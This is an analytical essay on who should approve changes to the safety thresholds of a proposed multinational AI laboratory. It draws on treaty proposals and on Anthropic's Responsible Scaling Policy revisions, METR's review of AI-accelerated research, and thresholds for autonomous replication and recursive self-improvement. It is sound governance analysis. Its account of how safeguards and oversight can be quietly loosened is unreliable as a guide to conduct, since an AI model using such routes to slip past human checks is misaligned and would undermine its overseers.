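# Who may change the safety thresholds and policies of a multinational AI laboratory

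## What a joint AI laboratory is and what changing its safety policy means

A frontier AI laboratory is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable. Today these laboratories are companies, and several of them publish a safety policy, which sets out which abilities in a model would be dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do once a model has them. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them.

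A joint AI laboratory would be a frontier laboratory that several states found, fund and govern together. The member governments would vote in a council, and a management team made up of a director and senior staff would run the laboratory from day to day. The founding treaty would have to separate reserved decisions, which need the council's approval, from delegated decisions, which management or an expert body may take alone. It is not obvious where changes to the safety policy belong in this division.

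No joint laboratory exists. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that middle powers have failed for years even to get close to the frontier. He also writes that they might try harder because in 2026 the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading model, and cut off allied countries as a side effect.

The closest thing to an attempt at a joint AI laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's launch announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in starting resources. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states would be the laboratory's shareholder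 and that the laboratory would choose its own projects. The founders have not yet picked its leadership, and they expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the governments are still setting up the legal entities. The Libnanews article does not mention a safety policy or who would set one, which is unsurprising at this stage.

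### The proposals, and who would vote in them

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed the most radical design, a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do.) Signatory states would ban everyone else from training runs above a set amount of computation. The suggested threshold was 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The paper calls for this threshold to fall over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, but names no one to lower it. The facility would stop building if a system was "not proven safe", and would move on to powerful general-purpose systems once its earlier ones were "deemed to be sufficiently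 safe". The paper doesn't say who would make these judgments, and it gives no voting rule. Another paper on the same consortium, *Taking control* (2023), comes closer to naming a decision-maker. It says innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it would be safe and beneficial, wording that doesn't cover what happens if the leaders and the experts disagree.

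Other designs borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but use it loosely. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent opinion on its form, function or purpose. *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is among the most detailed designs. It proposes a laboratory much larger than EFAI, with €30 to €35 billion for the first three years. Each member state would send one political representative to a governing board, on which the European Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. Votes would depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

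CFG is also the most explicit about safety rules. Management and a board of independent experts would draft a "Safety and Security Framework" based on existing company policies, and the governments' board would give final approval. The expert board and the director of security would then make sure that staff follow it. The governance chapter contains no procedure for amending the framework, so it is unclear whether the governments' board would also approve later versions. Its approval of the first version suggests that it would, but CFG wants to limit political influence to high-stakes strategic matters and does not say whether revisions count as such.

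The remaining model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. A minority could therefore delay these decisions for two months but needed broader support to block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

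Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its author describes the draft as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and eight other founding members would hold 15% between them; other countries could buy in. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the vote. The main proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty does not include this condition.

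The draft's only sentence on the safety policy commits the project to a "responsible scaling policy" that members with a supermajority of the votes must first approve. The draft has no separate rule for amending that policy, and amendments are not on its list of major decisions, so they would pass by simple majority. Read literally, this would let the United States, with 52% of the votes, loosen on its own a policy that took two-thirds of the votes to adopt. Forethought may well not intend this.

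### One clause and four ways to change it

An invented laboratory makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that twelve governments found a joint laboratory and that each has one vote in its council (a simplification, since the proposals above tend to weight votes by money). A director heads the management. The council also appoints a scientific committee of independent specialists, who review test results and advise both the director and the governments. The laboratory's safety policy contains the following clause:

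> If a model can substantially help a person with a first degree in biology make a dangerous pathogen, the laboratory will keep the model's weights in its high-security facility and block requests for such help. The laboratory will test every new model for this ability before release, and the scientific committee will review the results.

The clause extends an example from CFG, which suggests that a certain level of ability in synthetic biology might call for extra monitoring and stronger protection against model theft. The clause has three parts. "Substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen", given to a person of that training, is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. The secure facility and the blocking of requests are required safeguards, which must be in place once a model crosses the threshold. The last sentence is an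 evaluation commitment, a promise about which tests the laboratory runs, how often, and who reviews the results.

The most visible way to change the policy is a formal amendment to its text, because everyone can compare the old wording with the new and argue about it. For example, the laboratory might replace "a first degree" with "a doctorate". Depending on the rest of the wording, the safeguards would then apply only when a model helps people who already know a great deal, or only when it helps beginners.

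The laboratory can also change what the threshold means in practice, without changing its wording, by replacing the test. The clause requires a test but does not specify which one. Suppose the laboratory has been running a practical trial, in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory procedures with and without the model's help, and management replaces it with a written exam that takes an afternoon. Some models that would have failed the trial will now pass, and some that would have passed will now fail.

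Someone then has to interpret the results and make a determination, which is a finding that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold. For example, volunteers working with the model might complete six of ten steps in the practical trial, while volunteers working without it complete four. Two honest biologists could disagree about whether two extra steps amount to "substantial help". If the director decides that they do not, the laboratory releases the model without the safeguards. It will probably do the same with the next model that gets a similar score, because the first finding serves as a precedent.

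Finally, the laboratory can grant an exception when everyone accepts that the model has crossed the threshold. For example, a vaccine institute in one member country may ask for a version that does not block its requests, or management may ask to release the model before the secure facility is ready because construction is three months behind schedule. An exception can be narrow and sensible, but renewing it often enough in effect changes the policy.

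Suppose that the treaty makes every formal amendment a reserved decision and requires nine of the twelve votes. The governments then control only one of the four routes for changing the safety policy. A director who wants to release a model can still choose an easier test, read an ambiguous score generously or grant a temporary exception, all without changing the text that the governments approved. The voting requirement may even push changes onto these other routes, since a director who cannot get nine votes in time has more reason to use one that needs no vote. The published proposals have this weakness. CFG gives governments the approval of the framework and leaves its daily application to an expert board and a security director. Forethought requires a supermajority for the policy, but an expert committee may decide when a system has reached AGI, which is itself a determination.

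Locking all four routes is possible but has drawbacks. Tests eventually stop being informative because their questions leak into training data or every new model gets full marks. A laboratory that runs ten dangerous-capability tests on each of five models a year produces fifty sets of results. Twelve governments would need their own specialists to vote on these results sensibly, and the scientific committee exists to spare them that need.

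### Telling loosening from tightening

An obvious compromise is to let management tighten the policy on its own but require the council's approval to loosen it. A change loosens the policy if it permits more risk than the old text did, and tightens it if it permits less. However, it is sometimes unclear which of these a change does until somebody has judged the facts.

An amendment might narrow a threshold from "a dangerous pathogen" to "a pathogen that spreads from person to person", so that it covers four models instead of ten. The wording alone does not show whether this reduces safety, which depends on the six models no longer covered. If all six were false alarms, models that helped with organisms too weak or too hard to handle to cause a disaster, the amendment does not reduce safety and frees the security staff to guard the four that matter. But if one of them could help somebody make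 anthrax, which hardly spreads between people but can still kill a great many of them, the amendment makes the laboratory less safe.

A treaty could get round this by defining a loosening mechanically, as any change that frees a model from a safeguard the old text would have required. This test is simple to apply, but it sends harmless corrections to the council along with dangerous ones. The alternative is to ask whether the change increases risk, which is closer to what the governments care about, but someone has to judge that before it is clear whether the council gets a vote. If management makes the judgment, it decides which of its own changes the governments will see. Amendments that loosen some rules and tighten others are even harder to classify, such as one that narrows the threshold and doubles the security for the models that remain above it.

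A safety limit can also loosen when nobody changes it. In the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues designed, the compute threshold would have to fall over time to remain equally strict, because a fixed amount of computation yields a more capable model as algorithms improve. A fixed compute threshold therefore loosens each year without any amendment, test, determination or exception, and a rule that requires approval only for changes will not cover this.

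### Why the council's approval is in dispute

The case for requiring member governments to approve policy changes starts from management's incentives. Management answers for results, and the results that outsiders notice are new models. When a safeguard delays a release, the director feels the effect immediately, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and would fall mostly on people in the member countries. Their governments joined because of a particular safety policy, and if management can rewrite it alone, they have agreed in advance to any change management makes. With a vote, even a government on the losing side at least knows that the policy has changed.

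Governments may be no more cautious than the people they supervise, although the argument assumes they are. CFG warns that member countries with influence over funding might favour projects that benefit their own industries, and it cites political interference at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as cases to avoid. The same pressure could affect a safety vote, because a government whose companies are waiting for a model has a reason to find that the model is below the threshold.

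The main case against approval is that it may turn early guesses into rules that are hard to change. Published proposals already differ widely. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training outside the joint project to 10^24 operations; in 2026 Forethought suggested that members should need the project's permission above 10^27, a thousand times more. Part of the gap reflects different views of the danger, so it does not measure how quickly a number goes out of date, but it does show that twelve governments could sincerely adopt a figure that other serious people would soon find far too low or far too high. Forethought expects its own figure to vary and leaves the adjustment to the organisation. Under its voting rules, it again seems that a simple majority could make the adjustment, and so the United States could make it alone.

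Under a supermajority rule, four governments out of twelve could block a dangerous loosening of the policy, but they could also block a new safeguard after the scientific committee has found a danger that nobody foresaw when the policy was written. How much this matters depends on how often a safety policy needs to change and what kinds of changes it needs. Companies have been revising their own safety policies since 2023, which provides a record of both. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years.

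## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: nine versions in under three years

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first document of its kind from any AI developer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy's revisions are therefore the longest record of how a frontier laboratory changes its own safety rules.

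Anthropic revised the policy three times in the first 29 months, then five times between late February and early July 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing. Activating part of the policy means applying existing text, so the report is not evidence of a tenth version.

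### Who approves a change

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is a staff member who oversees how the company carries out the policy and decides how to interpret it. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog, but it does not have to give advance notice. The same procedure applies to all amendments, from correcting typing errors to removing safeguards.

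The Trust consists of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic's performance. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which draws on the company's October 2026 listing filing, the Trust's power comes from a special class of share that lets it elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

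Even the Trust's majority on the board may depend on the founders. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust alone fills three of the seven seats, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, fill another three. The Trust nominates the last director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If this account is right, the Trust gets its fourth seat, and so its majority, only with a candidate the founders can accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

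The board must consult the Trust before voting on an amendment, but it may then ignore the Trust's view. If the Trust had a right of consent, it could stop the amendment by refusing. The policy uses both arrangements. When Anthropic selects outside reviewers for its risk reports, it must consult the board and obtain the Trust's approval, whereas amendments require the board's approval and only consultation with the Trust. The Trust could respond to an amendment it dislikes by replacing directors, but that takes time, and the new text would apply in the meantime. Governments with only a right of consultation in a joint laboratory would be in a similar position. They would hear about a loosening of the policy before it happened, but could stop it only by threatening the people who run the laboratory.

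### The versions at a glance

The directions in this table follow the definitions of loosening and tightening given earlier. Anthropic does not use these labels, and several classifications are debatable.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Checkpoint instead of a threshold for autonomous replication; longer testing interval; no prespecified tests; new internal reports | Mixed, mostly loosening |
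| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research | Mostly tightening |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders outside the scope of the security standard | Loosening |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Industry recommendations and competitor-dependent commitments in place of unconditional ones; regular risk reports | Loosening, with more reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer wording on the research threshold and on pausing | Mostly clarification |
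| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust's approval of outside reviewers | Tightening |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold again; new rules on who sees risk reports | Mixed |

### Version 2.0 and the end of fixed tests

In version 1.0, Anthropic arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 required better security and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not get the next level's safeguards ready in time. It also specified many details of the testing, including how often to test and how much computation to use to draw out a model's abilities.

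Version 2.0 removed much of this. One trigger for ASL-3 had been autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, the company runs further tests and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards no longer apply automatically. Anthropic made the change because it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. The change is a loosening by the mechanical definition, but it added little risk if Anthropic was right about the danger.

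The new policy also required a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model instead of three. (A fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, also triggers an assessment.) Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The change loosens the policy, but the technical justification is believable, and a council would have had trouble checking it without asking the testers.

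The most instructive change for a joint laboratory is in how Anthropic tests its models. Version 1.0 relied on prespecified evaluations, which the board was supposed to approve in advance. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Since version 2.0, it has had to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below each threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that if Anthropic cannot make this case, it will act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

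That fallback makes the new approach stricter, since the company has to show that a model is safe enough. But outsiders no longer have a fixed standard to check the result against, and the people who build the model now write the argument that it falls below the threshold. Anthropic had an interest in more freedom, so its account deserves some caution. Still, if one company's board could not keep up with approving tests, a council of twelve governments whose delegates need instructions from their capitals would be unlikely to do better.

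Some changes in version 2.0 clearly tightened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, began writing formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and provided for internal criticism and outside expert input. Other changes loosened the policy. For example, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers, arguing that these models were not yet dangerous.

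Version 2.0 also widened the exception that let Anthropic relax its own restrictions. Williams and Freund report that version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This made every safeguard in the policy conditional on what competitors did, but Anthropic left it out of the changelog's list of notable changes. Members of a joint laboratory who rely on management's summary of an amendment could similarly miss its most important sentence.

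### The lapses of 2024

When it released version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of version 1.0. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page about the policy:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended. The delay, it says, gave its teams time to draw out the model's abilities better.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy with what it considered better ones. On one reading of the policy, this required an amendment.
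- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required, a sixfold buffer between the current model and the threshold. It did not think that anybody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence.

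Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track its compliance.

Only some of the lapses support the call for flexibility. The deadline, the placeholder tasks and the sixfold buffer were rules that had become outdated or that nobody could apply precisely, and Anthropic changed the rule each time. The requirement to use the missing test techniques, however, was sound. Staff had not followed it, and the remedy was to keep better track. Testing three days late hardly matters, but a model tested without such techniques can look weaker than it is, so a laboratory could fail to notice that the model has crossed a threshold.

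The late tests were therefore probably not the most serious of the four lapses, although the exact deadline made them the easiest to notice. This is an advantage of exact rules, since nobody could have said that Anthropic was three days late if it had promised only to test "regularly". A joint laboratory could keep the exact deadline but let the director exceed it by, say, two weeks, if the director reports the delay and the reason to the council. Without such a provision, staff would have to choose between rushing the tests and breaking the rule, because no council would meet to vote on a three-day extension.

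### Two amendments in the spring of 2025

Version 2.1 changed what the policy covered, although Anthropic described it as a set of minor clarifying updates. The company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it split its threshold for AI research into two. Both changes tightened the policy, but partly on paper, because Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards it expected the weapons threshold to require.

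In the same version, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It argued that the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its web page mentions only the new promise, so readers have to find the old one in the changelog.

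Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which defines the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees who work secretly for a government. Version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated the standard.

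Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals on almost any question, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That may well be correct, but it does not show whether Anthropic could have met the old wording eight days later, which any supervisor would ask given the timing.

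This footnote would be far more contentious in a joint laboratory. Staff would come from many countries, some on loan from government institutes, and if an employee were secretly working for a state, that state might be one of the laboratory's members. Whether the laboratory must guard against such employees depends partly on how far the members trust each other, which management is badly placed to judge for them.

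### Version 3.0 and the promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented the policy as a public pledge not to train or release potentially catastrophic models until safeguards had made the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic unilaterally promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and it writes that it cannot commit to them by itself. For the more dangerous abilities, they include security that could probably keep out well-resourced attackers, roughly Security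 Level 4 on RAND's scale.

Other commitments fall between these two and depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying development and release where necessary. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

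According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strict future safeguards that it could relax if others lagged behind, but now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. They stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. Version 3.0 therefore loosens future obligations but tightens reporting. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this.

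A laboratory can also get around an approval rule by moving a requirement from its policy into a separate plan, where changes no longer need the approval of those who vote on the policy. Anthropic's amendment procedure applies to its policy but not to the Roadmap, which the company describes as subject to change. The company must report changes to the Roadmap's goals, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the system worked as intended in at least one case, when the company completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards about three months early and took it off the list in October 2026.

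### Four more versions in under five months

The revisions after version 3.0 were smaller. In version 3.1, Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated AI research (see the next section for its history) and stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. It considered both changes clarifications.

Version 3.2 is the only revision that tightened the policy without loosening any part of it. It let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings for the trustees. The approval power matters because reviewers may be reluctant to criticise management if management alone picks them. However, the new power covers the evidence about risk, and Anthropic still only consults the Trust on amendments to the policy.

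Version 3.3 is harder to classify. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording covers more weapons, because the potential consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19. But it also requires more than significant help from the model. The model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could carry out the whole project without recruiting one.

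Some models could cross the old threshold but not the new one, such as a model that saves an expert team months of work but cannot replace its leading scientist. Others could cross only the new one, if they can replace the specialist but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic's stated reason for the change, that the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about, does not show which group is larger. A council told only that the change was a refinement could not know whether it had approved more risk or less.

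Under version 3.4, unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance as before. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change means fewer people could notice a misleading report and object to it. Anthropic also committed to disclosing every redaction in the public reports, at least in general terms, which it said it was already doing.

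### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly with a collective-action argument. The risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research or influence events. A promise to stop even if others don't could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

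In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) describes two more problems. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The second problem was that a company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security without government help, and the US government had shown little interest in safety regulation.

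Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them makes future agreements harder, between laboratories and with governments. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz concludes that the policy amounts to a plan that outsiders have to take on trust, because Anthropic can change the text at any time. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*) that the company had said from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy rapidly.

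Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and point out that the widened exception had already made the promise conditional. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little to the risk competitors were already causing, even when this was untrue. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep. But they also think that a real pause would have warned the world more credibly than a risk report can, and that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else.

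The collective-action argument is a strong case against stopping unconditionally but a weaker one for this rewrite, because the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lagged behind. The rewrite also didn't remove the temptation that Williams and Freund describe, since Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add little to the risk that others create.

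### Whether governments could use the same argument

How far the argument applies to a joint laboratory depends on the laboratory's position. It would not apply to the worldwide monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, because the monopoly would have no lawful competitor to fall behind. A joint laboratory with a clear lead could not rely on the argument either. Anthropic's own policy is a guide here, because it requires the company to delay when it is well ahead.

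A laboratory the size of EFAI would start far behind the American companies. It could fairly argue that pausing would achieve little, because the frontier would move on much as before. But it could not argue that the world would lose a responsible leader, because it would not be leading. It would also still have a duty to protect its member countries, where a model that escaped its controls inside the laboratory, or was stolen, could do harm whatever competitors were doing.

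Governments can also do things that Anthropic said it could not do alone. They can regulate the companies on their territory, negotiate with other states, and lend the laboratory their security services. Public funding would let a laboratory survive a pause that might drive away a company's customers and investors. But a group of middle powers cannot legislate for developers in the United States or China, and finance ministers may eventually stop funding a laboratory that releases nothing.

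But governments might be more tempted by the argument than a company is, because they compete for military power as well as for markets. A minister who says that a rival state is about to overtake the laboratory may be relying on secret intelligence that the other members cannot check. Such claims would be hard to refute and useful to anyone who already wanted to loosen the policy.

This suggests treating changes that management justifies by pointing to competitors differently from changes it justifies by better tests. Biologists can judge whether a new test measures dangerous knowledge more accurately. How far ahead a rival is and how much extra risk the members should accept as a result are political questions, and governments hold much of the evidence. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in its risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve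 them, but the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors create the risk anyway.

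## Anthropic's automated research threshold: a definition revised as models approached it

Anthropic reworded its capability threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026 as its models approached it, and in November the company told investors that it had met the latest version. Anthropic counts the threshold as met when AI does so much of the work of building AI that progress becomes much faster. Each model could then help build a better one in less time, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other dangers in the policy might then arrive before the safeguards against them were ready.

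The exact wording matters because a narrower definition delays two of the company's duties, which can apply only once a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic calls it "highly capable." If a risk report covers such a model and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need, the company must arrange an external review. Its promise to delay development when it is clearly ahead of competitors also applies only to highly capable models.

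### Three wordings in under five months

In February's version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which it called a working definition. The policy did not explain how to measure the progress made in that period.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April revision, replaced this with two separate routes across the threshold. On the first, the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second route is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

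- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

In February, the baseline was the pace of certain past years, which anyone with the data could estimate. In April, Anthropic changed it to the pace of a hypothetical present in which AI contributed little to research, a pace nobody can observe. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its edits to this threshold were substantive and not just clarifications.

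Anthropic added a footnote in April to explain what "double" means. If developers use three times as much computing power for training in a normal year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, the result is a ninefold improvement. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81, so a laboratory that has doubled its rate of progress achieves an 81-fold improvement in one year. Anthropic adds that this differs from making researchers twice as productive, because doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

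The difference already mattered in practice. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming the new code was as good and as compact as the old. Others at METR disagree. If he is right, anyone who took "double" to mean productivity would have concluded by the summer that the threshold had been crossed, but his figure does not settle the question under the footnote.

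Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, added a second comparison. The rate of progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. Anthropic made the change after discussing whether to count cases in which overall progress is constant or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. It decided not to count them, because the trend may continue without accelerating if other factors keep offsetting the help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

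The changelog does not mention a smaller difference. Version 3.1 required that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that it "seems likely to". The old wording excluded very little, because almost any acceleration could lead to more. The new wording requires a forecast, about which careful, well-informed people can disagree.

### The same facts under each wording

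In a simplified example, a laboratory measures its models' ability on an index that rose by 10 points a year before AI helped much with research. That pace is both the average for 2018–2024 and the fastest extended pace on record. Any acceleration is assumed to look likely to continue.

| Case | Actual pace | Expected pace without AI | February wording | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
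| AI makes up for a slowdown | 10 | 5 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| AI and other causes speed up progress | 20 | 12 | Arguably met | Not met | Not met |
| AI alone doubles the pace | 20 | 10 | Met | Met | Met |

In the first case, the easy ideas have run out and progress would have halved without AI, which has kept it at its old pace. The actual pace is twice the pace expected without AI, so the April wording counts this as dramatic acceleration even though the pace has not risen. In the second case, the laboratory has doubled its pace from 10 points to 20, but 2 of the extra 10 points come from other causes, such as a larger staff. The expected pace without AI is therefore 12 points, and twice that is 24, so the laboratory falls short under the April and July wordings. It arguably meets the February wording, which has no separate test of how much other causes contributed.

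The July wording keeps all the April conditions, adds one and makes another harder to satisfy. Any facts that meet it therefore also meet the April wording, but facts that meet the April wording may not meet the July one. By the mechanical definition of loosening, the July edit could only loosen the threshold. The April edit tightened the threshold by adding the route through full replacement of the research staff, but loosened it by requiring a judgement about causes.

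### METR's review

Anthropic's August risk report covered the company's models up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

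METR then spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published the results on 5 November. According to METR's description of its access, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and around 15 interviews with key employees. It held back relevant information in a small number of cases, and the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies it works with give it access to models and free use of them.

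METR's main measurement used Anthropic's index of model ability, which combines many test results and is Anthropic's own version of an index published by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR also drew on the interviews and internal documents, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

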